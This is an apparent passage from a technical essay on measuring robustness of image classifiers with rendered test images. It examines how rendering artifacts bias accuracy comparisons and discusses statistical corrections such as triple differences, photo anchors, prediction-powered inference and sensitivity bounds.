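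Shadows may be missing or wrong when the tester renders an object separately and then places it in a scene. The robotics project *ConCent* (2026) renders objects separately from the robot and the table, so the objects cast no shadows until a later step adds approximate ones. In *A Real-time Method for Inserting Virtual Objects into Neural Radiance Fields* (2023), some shadows are missing because the method applies the same incoming light to every point on the object. In another case, the object shows red reflections from a part of the wooden table that its own shadow should have darkened.

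A missing shadow is hardly noticeable against a plain white background, but on a tabletop it can make a mug appear to float. If floating objects are harder to recognize, a test that moves the mug from a white background to a tabletop overstates the effect of the background. *Stay in Touch!* (2022) finds that cast shadows influence whether people judge a virtual object to be touching a surface. The experiment tested human judgments of contact, so it doesn't show whether an image classifier needs the shadow to name the object.

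### How much single artifacts matter

Sudhakar and colleagues measured the effects of several of these artifacts separately. They photographed household objects on a table in a room with known lamp positions, then built a digital twin, a 3D copy of the same room and objects. They made versions of the clean copy with one artifact each, such as holes or blurred texture. They imitated baked-in reflections by lighting the objects with a harsher light than the one in the room. They rendered 1,000 images per object for every version, trained a detector ten times on each version, and tested it on the photographs.

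| Artifact in the training renders | All 16 objects (mAP) | Pitcher | Pudding box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 90.4 | 83.8 |
| Light cut to 10% | 81.1 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Holes, most severe level | 80.0 | 91.5 | 78.6 |
| Wrong light on the objects | 72.9 | 91.8 | 4.8 |
| Blurred texture, most severe level | 71.0 | 90.4 | 43.6 |
| Uneven mesh surface, most severe level | 65.7 | 4.7 | 85.8 |

On average, holes and low light barely affected detection, while an uneven surface lowered it by 16 points. The effects on individual objects varied much more than these averages. The wrong light nearly eliminated detection of the pudding box without reducing detection of the pitcher, and the uneven surface did the reverse. Sudhakar and colleagues found that the detector most often confused the uneven pitcher with the coffee can, which has a similar shape and color.

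These detectors were trained on flawed renders and tested on photographs, whereas an audit usually tests a model on renders after training it on photographs. A detector trained on uneven pitchers may learn the wrong shape, which can't happen to a model that is first shown an uneven pitcher in a test. The figures therefore don't measure the size of the bias in an audit, but they make it doubtful that one correction would suit every artifact and object. The result for low light also counts against the worry about exposure. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that networks already normalize brightness, although they darkened only the training images.

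### An unfamiliar pose in an unfamiliar style

The gap between a network's accuracy on photographs and on renders can change with the factor tested even if the rendering artifact doesn't. Suppose renders of a chair look equally plastic from every angle. A network trained on photographs may recognize a plastic-looking chair in its usual pose and a photographed chair that is upside down, but fail to recognize a chair that is both plastic-looking and upside down.

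| | Usual pose | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80% | 65% |
| Renders | 60% | 35% |

In this invented example, the rendered style costs 20 points at the usual pose, and the unusual pose costs 15 points on photographs. If the two costs simply added up, accuracy on renders at the unusual pose would be 80 − 20 − 15 = 45%. It is 35%, so the combination costs 10 points more than the sum. Statisticians call this extra cost an interaction, and here it is the same quantity as the gap change:

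[R(f₀) − R(f₁)] − [P(f₀) − P(f₁)] = (60 − 35) − (80 − 65) = 10 points.

One reason to expect such an interaction is that training data may contain each kind of change but not both together. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example of a training set with some images of unusual brightness and some of unusual contrast, but none with both. Similarly, a photographic dataset might include a few upside-down chairs and a few chairs from computer games, but hardly any upside-down chairs from computer games.

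In a simple model of classification, a network labels an image correctly when its score for the right label exceeds its score for every other label. Suppose the odd pose and the rendered style each reduce the right label's lead over its closest rival by 6 units. An image with a lead of 10 is still labeled correctly after either change but not after both, so the combination reduces accuracy by more than the sum of the separate effects. An image with a lead of 5 is mislabeled after either change alone, and adding the other makes no further difference. The direction of the bias depends on how many images of each kind the test contains, so the theory alone doesn't determine it.

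Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, found both patterns in experiments with over 100,000 trained models. Performance generally fell as they combined more differences between training and test data. But when the training data already contained a strong shortcut, adding a second problem, such as colors missing from the training set, caused almost no further loss. The general trend is weaker evidence for compounding than it seems, because two changes would also do more harm than one if their effects simply added up. The shortcut result is evidence against compounding. If an unusual pose dominates in the same way, the rendered style lowers performance less at that pose than at the usual one, so the drop measured on rendered images understates the drop on real images.

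Sudhakar and colleagues also tested their detectors on photographs of the same objects in other surroundings, with different poses and sizes, so their scores allow a more direct check.

| Training renders | Photographs of the copied room (mAP) | Photographs in other surroundings (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| Uneven mesh surface, most severe level | 65.7 | 20.3 |
| Wrong light on the objects | 72.9 | 62.7 |

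The uneven surface lowered performance by 16 points in the copied room and 47 elsewhere, so its effect was much larger in unfamiliar surroundings. The wrong light lowered it by 9 points in the copied room and less than 5 elsewhere. An auditor who assumed that the effects of surroundings and each factor were additive would have underestimated their combined effect for the uneven surface and overestimated it for the wrong light. The caution about detectors trained on renders also applies here.

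Compounding can also violate the weaker assumption behind model rankings, that the gap changes equally in both models. The rendered style may have little effect at any pose on a network trained on both drawings and photographs, but hurt a network trained only on photographs more as the pose becomes more unusual. The rendered test would then exaggerate the first network's advantage on pose.

### When a control changes more than its label

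Sarkar tested how a faulty image generator affects an audit. His method applies analysis of variance to the loss on each image, which is higher when the model's output is further from the correct answer. The tester generates images in which the factors vary independently, computes the F statistic for each factor, and adjusts the significance tests for the number of factors.

A high F means that the loss depends on the factor, not that many answers are wrong. In one of Sarkar's experiments, F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 after additional training, while the model's segmentation score improved from 0.948 to 0.998 out of 1.

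To test the generator, Sarkar compared a correct program with a faulty one on small images of colored shapes. In the faulty program, the control for drawing style also changed the object's size. The "rough" style enlarged it by 30%, and the "sketchy" style shrank it by 21%.

| Factor | F, correct generator | F, faulty generator |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Style | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Shape | 8.7 | 4.6 |
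| Position | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Color | 1.0 | 0.8 |

An auditor with only the faulty generator would conclude that style matters more than size, the reverse of the result from the correct generator. The experiment is small, and F for shape fell by 4.1 although the fault did not involve shape, so not every change in the table reflects a direct leak from one control into another. Still, a control may change more than the factor it is named for. In a 3D renderer, the "light intensity" control may also change the amount of grain, and the "distance" control may also change the amount of aliasing.

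Sarkar could recognize the fault by comparing the two generators. An auditor who suspects a renderer has no perfect renderer to compare it with, so they have to use photographs.

Sarkar acknowledges that his one-way analysis, which examines one factor at a time, does not estimate interactions. Such an analysis can miss failures like one reported by Leclerc and colleagues, whose network usually recognized a rendered orange at twice the normal zoom but failed at that zoom against one well-lit mountain landscape, because averaging over backgrounds hides the failure. Sarkar also proposes designs with as few as eight settings for five two-level factors. Eight settings are too few to separate all five main effects from the two-factor interactions, although he describes the main effects as unconfounded.

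A larger design with a multi-way analysis can estimate the interaction between zoom and background, but not the one between pose and rendered style if every image is a render, because style then has only one level.

### What better assets and settings can fix

Supporters of comparisons within renders can reply that many of these errors have known remedies. Using more samples per pixel reduces grain and aliasing, and the main drawback is longer computing time. Hodaň and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image at low quality and 12 minutes at high quality. Their cluster of 400 machines could produce 2.3 million low-quality or 48,000 high-quality images a day. At those 2019 speeds, a set the size of Ruiz and colleagues' (272,000 images) would take the cluster about three hours at low quality or almost six days at high quality.

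A tester can also re-render a small part of the set at higher quality. If the drop from bright to dark stays at 15 points with four times as many samples, grain is probably not the cause. This check requires no photographs, but it covers only the errors that the quality settings control.

Fixing bad 3D models takes more work. Downs and colleagues built a scanner that captures an object in ten minutes, and almost all of their meshes had no holes, although shiny objects sometimes came out deformed. Sudhakar and colleagues estimate that repairing an object by hand takes 6.8 hours if it has holes or an uneven surface, and four to eight hours if it has problems with lighting or texture. At 6.8 hours each, rebuilding all 2,618 meshes used by Galella and colleagues would take one artist about 17,800 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. An auditor with a limited budget may get a more reliable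 contrast from a few dozen carefully made objects than from thousands of average ones, but the result would cover fewer kinds of object.

Good assets can bring renders close to photographs. Detectors trained on the clean digital twin scored 81.9 on the real photographs, against 87.6 for detectors trained on photographs of the same room. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute the difference to how object edges are marked in the two sets. If an auditor could show that the rendering gap lies between 0 and 6 points at both factor levels, the within-render contrast could be wrong by at most 6 points. But the twin reproduces a single room, and the difference for a particular object or pose can be much larger than an average of 6 points. Better assets also reduce compounding only to the extent that the network responds to the improved renders as it does to photographs.

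## The view that a second comparison is needed

An auditor who suspects that the rendering gap changes with the factor can still use the rendered stress test. Economists have the same problem with parallel trends. Roth and colleagues suspect that in most applications researchers will not be confident that this assumption holds exactly. They recommend weakening it where possible and reporting how far it could fail before the conclusion changes. An auditor can treat the constant-gap assumption the same way, usually by making a second comparison.

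Let D be the drop in accuracy on renders between the reference condition and the tested level, T the drop on matching photographs, and Δ the gap change, so that D = T + Δ. If the auditor measures the drop for both a and b and subtracts, the result is

D_a − D_b = (T_a − T_b) + (Δ_a − Δ_b).

The letters a and b can stand for two models, a model and a group of people, or two objects. The result is unbiased if the two gap changes are equal, however large they are, whereas a single contrast requires the gap change to be zero. Economists use similar reasoning in the triple difference, which subtracts one difference-in-differences estimate from another. Olden and Møen (2022) show in *The Triple Difference Estimator* that the difference between two biased estimates is unbiased if both have the same bias. With this weaker assumption, the auditor learns only how much more accuracy a loses than b,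 not how much a loses on photographs.

### Two models on the same renders

Suppose that moving a cow from a pasture to a beach in rendered images lowers model A's score by 15 points and reference model B's by 9 on the same images. If artifacts in the beach scene account for 8 points in both models, the real drops are 7 and 1. Subtracting the measured drops gives the correct difference, 15 − 9 = 6 points, so the auditor doesn't need to know the size of the artifact effect. The comparison of ConvNeXt and Swin by Ruiz and colleagues has this structure, although it uses conserved-prediction rates instead of drops in points.

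The 8 points may have another cause. Image classifiers often learn from similar collections of photographs, so both models may rely on grass to recognize cows. If the artifacts have no effect and both models lose 8 points because the grass is gone, the rendered drops are still 15 and 9, and the difference is still 6. The subtraction then removes the 8-point effect of a shortcut that the auditor was trying to find.

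A better reference model would share A's reaction to artifacts but not its shortcut. An auditor could try to make one by retraining A's architecture on images of cows in randomly chosen surroundings. But if those images are made by pasting cut-out cows onto beaches and streets, the retrained model may also learn to ignore missing shadows. Its gap change would then be smaller than A's, and the subtraction would remove too little of the artifacts' effect.

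Models can also react very differently to the same image defect. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, added shot noise, which resembles the grain of a dim photograph, to ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 lost 19.0 points, ConvNeXt-B 10.0 and Swin-B 9.8. If a dark scene leaves similar grain in the renders, comparing ConvNeXt with Swin removes nearly all of its effect, but comparing ResNet-50 with either of them leaves about 9 points. Even ConvNeXt and Swin don't match on every defect. In a set of images with several defects at once, ConvNeXt lost 22.5 points from lower contrast and Swin lost 17.1.

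### People judging the same renders

Shared shortcuts are less of a problem when the reference is a group of people, since people have little trouble recognizing a cow on a beach. The subtraction then removes whatever makes an image hard for anyone, such as a mug's handle being out of sight. In Frey's landscape test, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 69 points when the camera was rotated and a human observer lost 18, a difference of 51 points.

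This design assumes that artifacts lower people's accuracy as much as the model's. People have long experience with cartoons, video games and bad photographs, and may hardly notice that a cow's hide looks like plastic. Suppose a model loses 15 points on renders, 8 of them because of artifacts, while people lose 2 points, none because of artifacts. The drops not caused by artifacts are 7 and 2, a difference of 5, but the auditor calculates 15 − 2 = 13, which still includes all 8 points caused by artifacts.

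If people score close to 100% at both levels, their drop in accuracy is near zero, and subtracting it from the model's drop changes almost nothing. Showing the images only briefly would lower human accuracy, but people and the model would then see them under different conditions.

### Control objects

A third design keeps one model and compares two kinds of object. Suppose the auditor thinks that a network recognizes kettles partly by the stove behind them. Vases appear in many settings, so they can serve as the control. The auditor moves both objects from a kitchen to a garden and subtracts the drop in performance on vases from the drop on kettles. Any general weakness with gardens, whether in renders or in photographs, cancels out, which leaves the network's reliance on stoves to recognize kettles.

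The assumption is that artifacts lower both objects' scores by the same amount. In the digital-twin experiment by Sudhakar and colleagues, however, wrong lighting in the training renders ruined detection of the pudding box but did not harm detection of the pitcher. If lighting errors affected an audit in the same way, an auditor who used the pitcher as the control would attribute a difference of about 80 points to the pudding box itself. Using many control objects is safer than using one, because the quirks of individual meshes partly average out.

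Averaging doesn't help if the two groups differ in a property that affects rendering. Suppose that moving a shiny object to the garden creates artifacts that lower the score by 12 points, because its texture still contains reflections of the room where it was scanned, and that artifacts from moving a matte object lower it by 4. These drops are the same for kettles and vases, but 80% of the kettles are shiny and only 20% of the vases are.

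| | Share shiny | Average artifact cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 80% | 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.4 points |
| Vases | 20% | 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 points |
| Vases, reweighted to the kettles' mix | 80% | 10.4 points |

The plain subtraction leaves 4.8 points of artifact in the result. The auditor can remove them by calculating the drop separately for shiny and matte vases, then averaging the two drops, weighted by the proportions of shiny and matte kettles.

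Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, find the same problem in economics. They study policies that affect only people who belong to a qualifying group and live in a state that has adopted the policy. Researchers often adjust each of the two difference-in-differences estimates for background characteristics and then subtract one from the other. This is generally invalid because the two estimates average over different mixes of people, and both should use the mix in the treated group. *Conditional Triple Difference-in-Differences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and finds that more robust methods of adjusting each estimate don't fix the problem.

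An auditor who can't find a well-matched control may find two imperfect ones. Roth and colleagues describe bracketing, which assumes that the treated group's trend without treatment would lie between those of two control groups. In the garden test, the controls could be matte vases, which render well, and chrome lamps, which render worse than kettles. If the vases lose 4 points, the lamps 10 and the kettles 15, the extra drop for kettles is between 5 and 11 points. The bracket fails if some artifact affects kettles more than lamps.

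### Photographs as a real anchor

An auditor can also measure the gap change directly with a real anchor, a small set of photographs matched to some of the rendered conditions. If accuracy falls from 60% to 45% on renders and from 80% to 73% on photographs, the gap change is 15 − 7 = 8 points. The auditor no longer needs the constant-gap assumption, but the photographs have to match the renders in everything that affects accuracy differently at the two levels. A real chair may need a string or a hand to hold it upside down, and if the renders leave out this support, the auditor will mistake the support's effect for a gap change.

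When the auditor corrects the rendered drop with this estimate, the renders disappear from the result:

D − Δ = D − (D − T) = T.

In the example, 15 − 8 = 7, which the auditor already knew from the photographs. Under conditions the auditor has photographed, the renders help explain the stress test's error, but they improve the estimate of the real drop only if they reduce sampling error. Otherwise, they help estimate the drop only under conditions without photographs.

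Estimates for other conditions require a new assumption about how the gap changes. Suppose an auditor tilts chairs and finds gaps of 20, 22 and 24 points at 0°, 30° and 60°. If the gap keeps growing at this rate, it will be 26 points at 90°, so the auditor subtracts 6 points, the growth since 0°, from the rendered drop there. This works if the error grows steadily with the angle, but fails if the mesh has a hole underneath that only comes into view beyond 60°.

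Existing photographs can rarely serve as an anchor, because the auditor has to know the factor levels. Drenkow and colleagues found that public image benchmarks usually lack the camera data recorded with each picture, partly because publishers remove these data for privacy. An auditor will usually have to take new photographs, and the number of photographs limits the precision.

### How many photographs the anchor needs

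With n photographs at each level, all of different objects, the standard error of the photographed drop is

√[P(f₀)(1 − P(f₀))/n + P(f₁)(1 − P(f₁))/n].

For 200 photographs per level and accuracies of 80% and 73%, this is √(0.16/200 + 0.197/200), or about 4.2 points. If the auditor has enough renders to make the renders' sampling error negligible, the estimated gap change has the same standard error. A gap change of 8 points is then 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and an auditor would detect it slightly less than half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the auditor needs about 440 photographs per level, or nearly 900 in total. Detecting a gap change half as large with the same reliability requires four times as many photographs.

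Photographing the same objects at both levels makes the estimate more precise. Some objects are easier to recognize than others in any pose, and this variation cancels when each object is compared with itself. Let b be the share of objects that the model recognizes only at the reference condition, and c the share it recognizes only at the tested level. The real drop is b − c, and its standard error for n objects is √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n].

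| Recognized only at reference | Recognized only at tested level | Standard error, 200 objects | Gap change of 8 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% (results unrelated) | 14.6% | 4.2 points | 1.9 |
| 14% | 7% | 3.2 points | 2.5 |
| 10% | 3% | 2.5 points | 3.2 |
| 7% | 0% | 1.8 points | 4.4 |

The real drop is 7 points in every row, but the standard error is smaller when fewer objects change from wrong to right. In the third row, about 150 objects, or 300 photographs, would be enough to detect the change in the gap 80% of the time.

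Photographing a few objects many times is much less efficient. Suppose the 200 photographs at each level show only 20 objects, ten times each, with different objects at the two levels. If the correlation between results for the same object is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the standard error rises from 4.2 to about 8.1 points. Roth and colleagues describe the same problem in studies that cover only a few states, where surveying more people in each state doesn't average out effects specific to that state. Rendering the same 20 meshes more times doesn't solve the problem either.

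### Combining a few photographs with many renders

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a small number of correct measurements with a large number of cheap predictions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use it to estimate how well a robot performs, with real trials as the measurements and simulated trials as the predictions. For an audit of an image classifier, the estimate of the real drop is

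average rendered drop over all objects + average of (photographed drop − rendered drop) over the photographed objects.

Badithela and colleagues call the second term the rectifier because it corrects the simulator's bias. In an audit, the rectifier is the estimated gap change with the sign reversed.

Suppose an auditor renders 2,000 objects and photographs 200 of them, chosen at random. The average rendered drop is 15 points for all 2,000 objects and 17 for the 200. The average photographed drop is 9. The estimate is 15 + (9 − 17) = 7 points. The photographs alone would give 9, but the 200 objects seem somewhat more sensitive to pose than the rest, since their rendered drop is larger. The two rendered averages don't cancel because the first covers all 2,000 objects and the second covers only the 200.

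With a large number of renders, the standard error depends on how much the difference between the drop on photographs and the drop on renders varies from object to object. If the two drops vary equally, the method gives a smaller standard error than photographs alone only when their correlation is above 0.5. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce a standard error of 2.5 points to about 1.6, while a correlation of 0.3 would increase it to about 3.0. Because this correlation is between drops, it can be low even when renders predict well which objects a model recognizes, since they can still predict poorly which ones it stops recognizing at an unusual pose.

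The robot results show how much depends on the correlation. Badithela and colleagues gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from one photograph. They tested two policies (programs that choose the robot's movements) on picking up objects and putting them down. One was a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was π₀, a general robot model fine-tuned on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 pairs of real and simulated results.

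| Policy | Starting positions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | five | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀ | four | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀ | three | about −0.05 | none |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include the fourth starting position, which was the hardest in simulation and in reality. Without it, π₀ succeeded with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the remaining failures. A simulator can therefore reproduce the difference between an easy and a hard condition without predicting results within the easy ones. With four positions, the benefit of extra simulations leveled off at about 500 because the 60 real trials limited the precision.

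Image audits could use parts of this procedure. For each real starting position, Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated trials that started within a 2-centimeter square around it, which made the simulated score less dependent on chance. An auditor could average several renders with slightly different camera positions for each photograph. Badithela and colleagues also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible on randomly selected starting positions. An auditor who did this only at the reference condition would reduce the gap there but perhaps not at the tested level, which could worsen the gap change.

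The method's guarantee requires the real trials to be a random sample from the conditions of interest. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this. No large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so they took their extra simulated objects from another collection. An auditor is most likely to violate the requirement by photographing whatever objects are cheap to buy and easy to turn over.

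Control variates, a related method, weight the simulated results by their correlation with the real ones. When Badithela and colleagues tried this method, adding simulations could reduce the share of confidence intervals that contained the true value. Their own method avoids this problem, but its intervals are wide. For the diffusion policy, the average interval was 0.187 wide on a scale from 0 to 1 with 60 real trials alone, and 0.16 wide with 700 simulations added.

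### Falsification checks

An auditor without photographs can look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. An orange looks much the same from every side, so tipping it over should hardly affect accuracy on photographs. If T is close to zero, then because D = T + Δ, any drop on renders estimates the gap change. A drop of 6 points would suggest a fault such as a badly scanned underside. The check can detect artifacts that oranges share with the objects under test, but not a fault that occurs only in a chair's mesh.

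Varying render quality tests one source of error at a time. Suppose the drop from a bright to a dark scene is 21 points with 64 samples per pixel, 17 with 256 and 15 with 1,024. Grain halves at each step, and so does the change in the drop, from 4 points to 2. If this continues, the drop will settle at 13 points, so the remaining grain accounts for 2 of the 15 points at 1,024 samples. Drenkow and colleagues varied the number of render cycles in tests on Blender images. This changed the segmentation scores of six models by less than 2 points, while lighting changed them by between 2.7 and 12.7. These models were trained on clean renders, so their tolerance of grain may not extend to models trained on photographs.

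With a second renderer, the auditor can measure the same drop twice:

D₁ − D₂ = (T + Δ₁) − (T + Δ₂) = Δ₁ − Δ₂.

The real drop cancels because both renderers show the same change. If the results differ by more than sampling error, the gap changed for at least one renderer. If they agree, the gap changes may both be zero, or they may be equal because both renderers use the same flawed meshes. Such agreement can be misleading. When Badithela and colleagues treated one simulated lighting setup as the real world and another as the simulator, the correlation between the two sets of results was about 0.97, compared with 0.59 between real and simulated results for the same policy and starting positions.

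Passing a check at small angles is limited evidence, because a constant rendering gap between 0° and 45° doesn't guarantee a constant gap at 180°. Roth and colleagues give a similar example from economics, in which boys and girls grow at the same rate until about age 13 and then diverge. Their parallel growth before 13 would not justify attributing the later difference to bar mitzvahs.

A small check may also miss a large problem. If the check and the main result have the same standard error and the same bias, a bias that the check detects half the time will also produce a false finding half the time. Reporting results only when the check passes can even increase the bias, because it selects samples in which chance has hidden it.

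Roth and colleagues describe an alternative, the non-inferiority test, which assumes that the violation is large and rejects that assumption only if the data show that it is small. An auditor might want to show that the gap change is less than 5 points in either direction. With 200 unpaired photographs per level, even an estimate of zero would not be enough, because the 95% limit on each side would be 1.645 × 4.2, or about 7 points. With the paired design, which has a standard error of 2.5 points, the limit for the same estimate would be 4.1 points, and the auditor could make the claim.

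### How large a gap change would erase the finding

Checks often find a small gap change, and the auditor then has to decide whether the main result survives. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, don't require parallel trends to hold exactly. They limit how much worse the violation can be after treatment than the differences in trends that researchers observe before it. For a rendered stress test, the corresponding limit is

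|Δ at the tested level| ≤ M × largest |Δ| found in the checks.

The auditor chooses M. Suppose the rendered drop is 15 points and the largest gap change in the checks is 4 points. Leaving sampling error aside, the real drop then lies in these ranges:

| M | Largest gap change allowed | Possible real drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 15 points |
| 1 | 4 points | 11 to 19 points |
| 2 | 8 points | 7 to 23 points |
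| 3 | 12 points | 3 to 27 points |
| 4 | 16 points | −1 to 31 points |

The finding that accuracy falls at all holds until M reaches 15/4 = 3.75. Roth and colleagues recommend reporting this number, called the breakdown value, as standard practice. The breakdown value depends on the claim. If the auditor claims that accuracy falls by at least 10 points, a gap change of 5 points is enough to undermine the claim, so the breakdown value is only 5/4 = 1.25.

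Sampling error lowers these values. If the rendered drop has a standard error of 2 points, its lower 95% limit is about 11 points, and the breakdown value for any drop at all falls to about 2.8. The checks have sampling error too. The confidence intervals of Rambachan and Roth account for this by widening when the checks are imprecise, so an auditor can't make a finding look robust by running a check too small to detect anything.

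The limit can take other forms. If photographs show that the gap grows by 1 point for every 15° of tilt, the auditor can assume that it continues to grow at that rate and allow some deviation. If there is good reason to think that rendering errors only make the unusual pose harder, the change in the gap can't be negative, and the rendered drop is an upper limit on the real one.

Conclusions generally become less secure the further they extend beyond the conditions that the auditor has checked. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends*, reanalyzed a study of a tax cut for French restaurants. The finding that profits rose in the first year held under a wide range of assumptions, but conclusions about the effect four years later were more fragile, because differences in trends add up over time. Rendering errors may likewise add up as a chair is tilted further from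 its usual pose.

A breakdown value of 3.75 is reassuring only if the checks resemble the main test. Roth and colleagues point out that a violation twice as large as any before treatment may be plausible if a severe recession begins when treatment does. For a chair, the equivalent would be checking only views of its well-scanned front and then testing a view of its missing underside.

*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) proposes a sensitivity analysis that checks whether different assumptions about the trend lead to the same conclusion. It compares a study to a crossword puzzle, in which an answer is more credible if it fits the clues both across and down. An auditor could similarly compare the estimates from a reference model, a control object and an extrapolated anchor. Agreement is more convincing if the estimates don't all depend on the same meshes.

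### Estimating effects with a causal model

The designs described so far add a comparison to a controlled experiment. Drenkow and colleagues propose a method for images in which several factors vary together, as in ordinary photographs. In dim light, for example, a photographer may choose a longer exposure, a wider aperture or a higher ISO setting (which amplifies the sensor's signal), and these can cause blur, shallow focus or noise, respectively. Comparing dark photographs with bright ones would mix all these effects.

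The auditor first draws a causal graph, in which arrows show which factors influence which others. The effect of a factor V on accuracy M is

E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)].

The term do(V = v) refers to a hypothetical set of images in which factor V always has the value v and the other factors vary as the graph implies. The auditor uses the graph to find which factors to adjust for, then trains a random forest to predict from the factor values whether the model will be right. For each image, the forest makes one prediction with V set to v′ and one with V set to v. The average difference between the predictions is the estimated effect.

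To test the method, Drenkow and colleagues created ten artificial domains from ImageNet's validation photographs. Each domain had 50,000 images and five kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise, with randomly drawn causal links between them. They estimated the effects for ConvNeXt-B, ResNet-50 and Swin-B from these images alone, then produced new images with one factor fixed at a time to obtain the true effects. The average error was between 0.76 and 0.91 points, while the effects averaged about 5 points.

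The effects depended strongly on what else was wrong with the image. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white, lowered ResNet-50's score by 29.1 points on otherwise clean photographs. In two of the artificial domains, where other corruptions were also present, the drops were 7.0 and 12.4 points. Many of the images that the noise would have spoiled were probably unrecognizable already. Similarly, in the experiments by Jeon and colleagues, a second problem did little further damage when a strong shortcut was present. The rendering gap could shrink at difficult factor levels for the same reason.

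The method doesn't require effects to be additive, because a random forest can represent interactions between factors. But the method averages over those interactions, so the result applies only to the mix of conditions in the data. The images also have to include enough different combinations of factors. If every dark photograph has a high ISO setting, the forest's predictions for dark photographs with a low setting are extrapolations.

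Some mistakes in the graph have little effect. Leaving out up to four causal links raised the average error by less than half a point, and adding false links hardly affected it. However, Drenkow and colleagues varied only the links. They assume the auditor has recorded every important factor, which they consider realistic for cameras because the physics of imaging is well understood. This assumption is harder to defend for backgrounds. Cows photographed on beaches may also be farther away or of a different breed, and the graph can't correct for these differences if nobody recorded them.

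In their Blender tests, Drenkow and colleagues varied lighting, exposure, aperture and render cycles together. Two segmentation models, GNM and SPAIR, had almost the same average score (57.8 and 57.5), but the effect of lighting was 12.7 points for GNM and 3.1 for SPAIR. The study measured these effects on renders and didn't compare them with results on photographs of the same scenes. To estimate a gap change with this method, an auditor would need to include both photographs and renders and treat image type as another factor that can interact with the rest.

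If the method were applied to photographs alone, there would be no rendering gap to correct. It would depend on the auditor having recorded all the important factors, rather than on the gap being constant. Drenkow and colleagues used simulated conditions because they found no public benchmark with enough camera data, so the method's accuracy on ordinary photographs remains unknown.

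## Whether the gap is constant in points, ratios or log-odds

The calculations so far have measured the gap between photographs and renders in percentage points. An auditor could also measure it as a ratio of the two accuracies or as a difference in log-odds. "The gap is constant" means something different in each case. When renders score far below photographs, the choice of scale can change the estimated accuracy drop on photographs by more than the entire drop measured on renders.

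Suppose a model's accuracy on renders falls from 50% at a usual pose to 40% at an unusual one, and its accuracy on photographs at the usual pose is 90%. The auditor has no photographs of the unusual pose and wants to predict the model's accuracy on them. If the gap between photographs and renders is constant in points, it stays at 40 points, and the prediction is 40 + 40 = 80%. If the ratio is constant instead, accuracy on photographs is 90/50 = 1.8 times accuracy on renders at both poses, and the prediction is 1.8 × 40 = 72%.

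Statisticians often convert percentages to log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At the usual pose, the odds are 90/10 = 9 on photographs and 50/50 = 1 on renders. If the gap is constant in log-odds, the odds on photographs would also be nine times the odds on renders at the unusual pose. The odds on renders there are 40/60, so the odds on photographs would be 6, which is an accuracy of 6/7, or 85.7%.

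The probit of a percentage is the point on the normal distribution (the bell curve) that has that percentage of the distribution below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So 50% is 0 probits, 90% is 1.28 and 40% is −0.25. Adding a constant gap of 1.28 probits to −0.25 puts photographs of the unusual pose at 1.03 probits, which is 84.8%.

| Gap constant in | Predicted accuracy on photographs | Real drop | Error of the 10-point rendered drop |
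|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 80% | 10 points | none |
| Ratio of accuracies | 72% | 18 points | 8 points too low |
| Log-odds | 85.7% | 4.3 points | 5.7 points too high |
| Probits | 84.8% | 5.2 points | 4.8 points too high |

"Ratio" is also ambiguous, because the auditor could compare error rates instead of accuracies. The error rate on renders rises from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2. The same factor would raise the error rate on photographs from 10% to 12%, which is an accuracy of 88%.

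Assuming a constant gap in points or a constant ratio can also predict impossible scores. At an easier pose where renders score 65%, a constant gap in points predicts 105% on photographs and a constant ratio predicts 117%. Log-odds and probits have no upper or lower limit, so a constant gap on either scale always predicts a score between 0% and 100%. In this example, a constant gap in log-odds predicts 94.4%.

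The choice matters much less when the gap is small. If renders fall from 75% to 65% and photographs start at 80%, the four predictions in the table become 70%, 69.3%, 71.2% and 71.0%.

### What each scale assumes about the images

A gap that is constant in points makes sense if rendering and pose cause errors on different images. Suppose half of the objects look right when rendered. The model recognizes all of them at the usual pose and 80% at the unusual one, in photographs and renders alike. The other half render badly, and the model recognizes 80% of them in photographs and none in renders, at either pose. Accuracy then falls from 90% to 80% on photographs and from 50% to 40% on renders, so the gap stays at 40 points.

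A constant ratio fits a case where pose and rendering act independently. For example, if an unusual pose makes the model misclassify one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, in both photographs and renders, accuracy falls from 90% to 72% on photographs and from 50% to 40% on renders. Ruiz and colleagues' conserved-prediction rate is a ratio of this kind.

Log-odds and probits fit the earlier model, in which the rendered style and the unusual pose each reduce the right label's lead over its closest rival by a fixed amount. If the leads follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every set of images, the gap is constant in probits. If they instead follow a logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails, the gap is constant in log-odds. The unusual pose causes fewer new errors on photographs than on renders because most photographs have a lead larger than the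 reduction.

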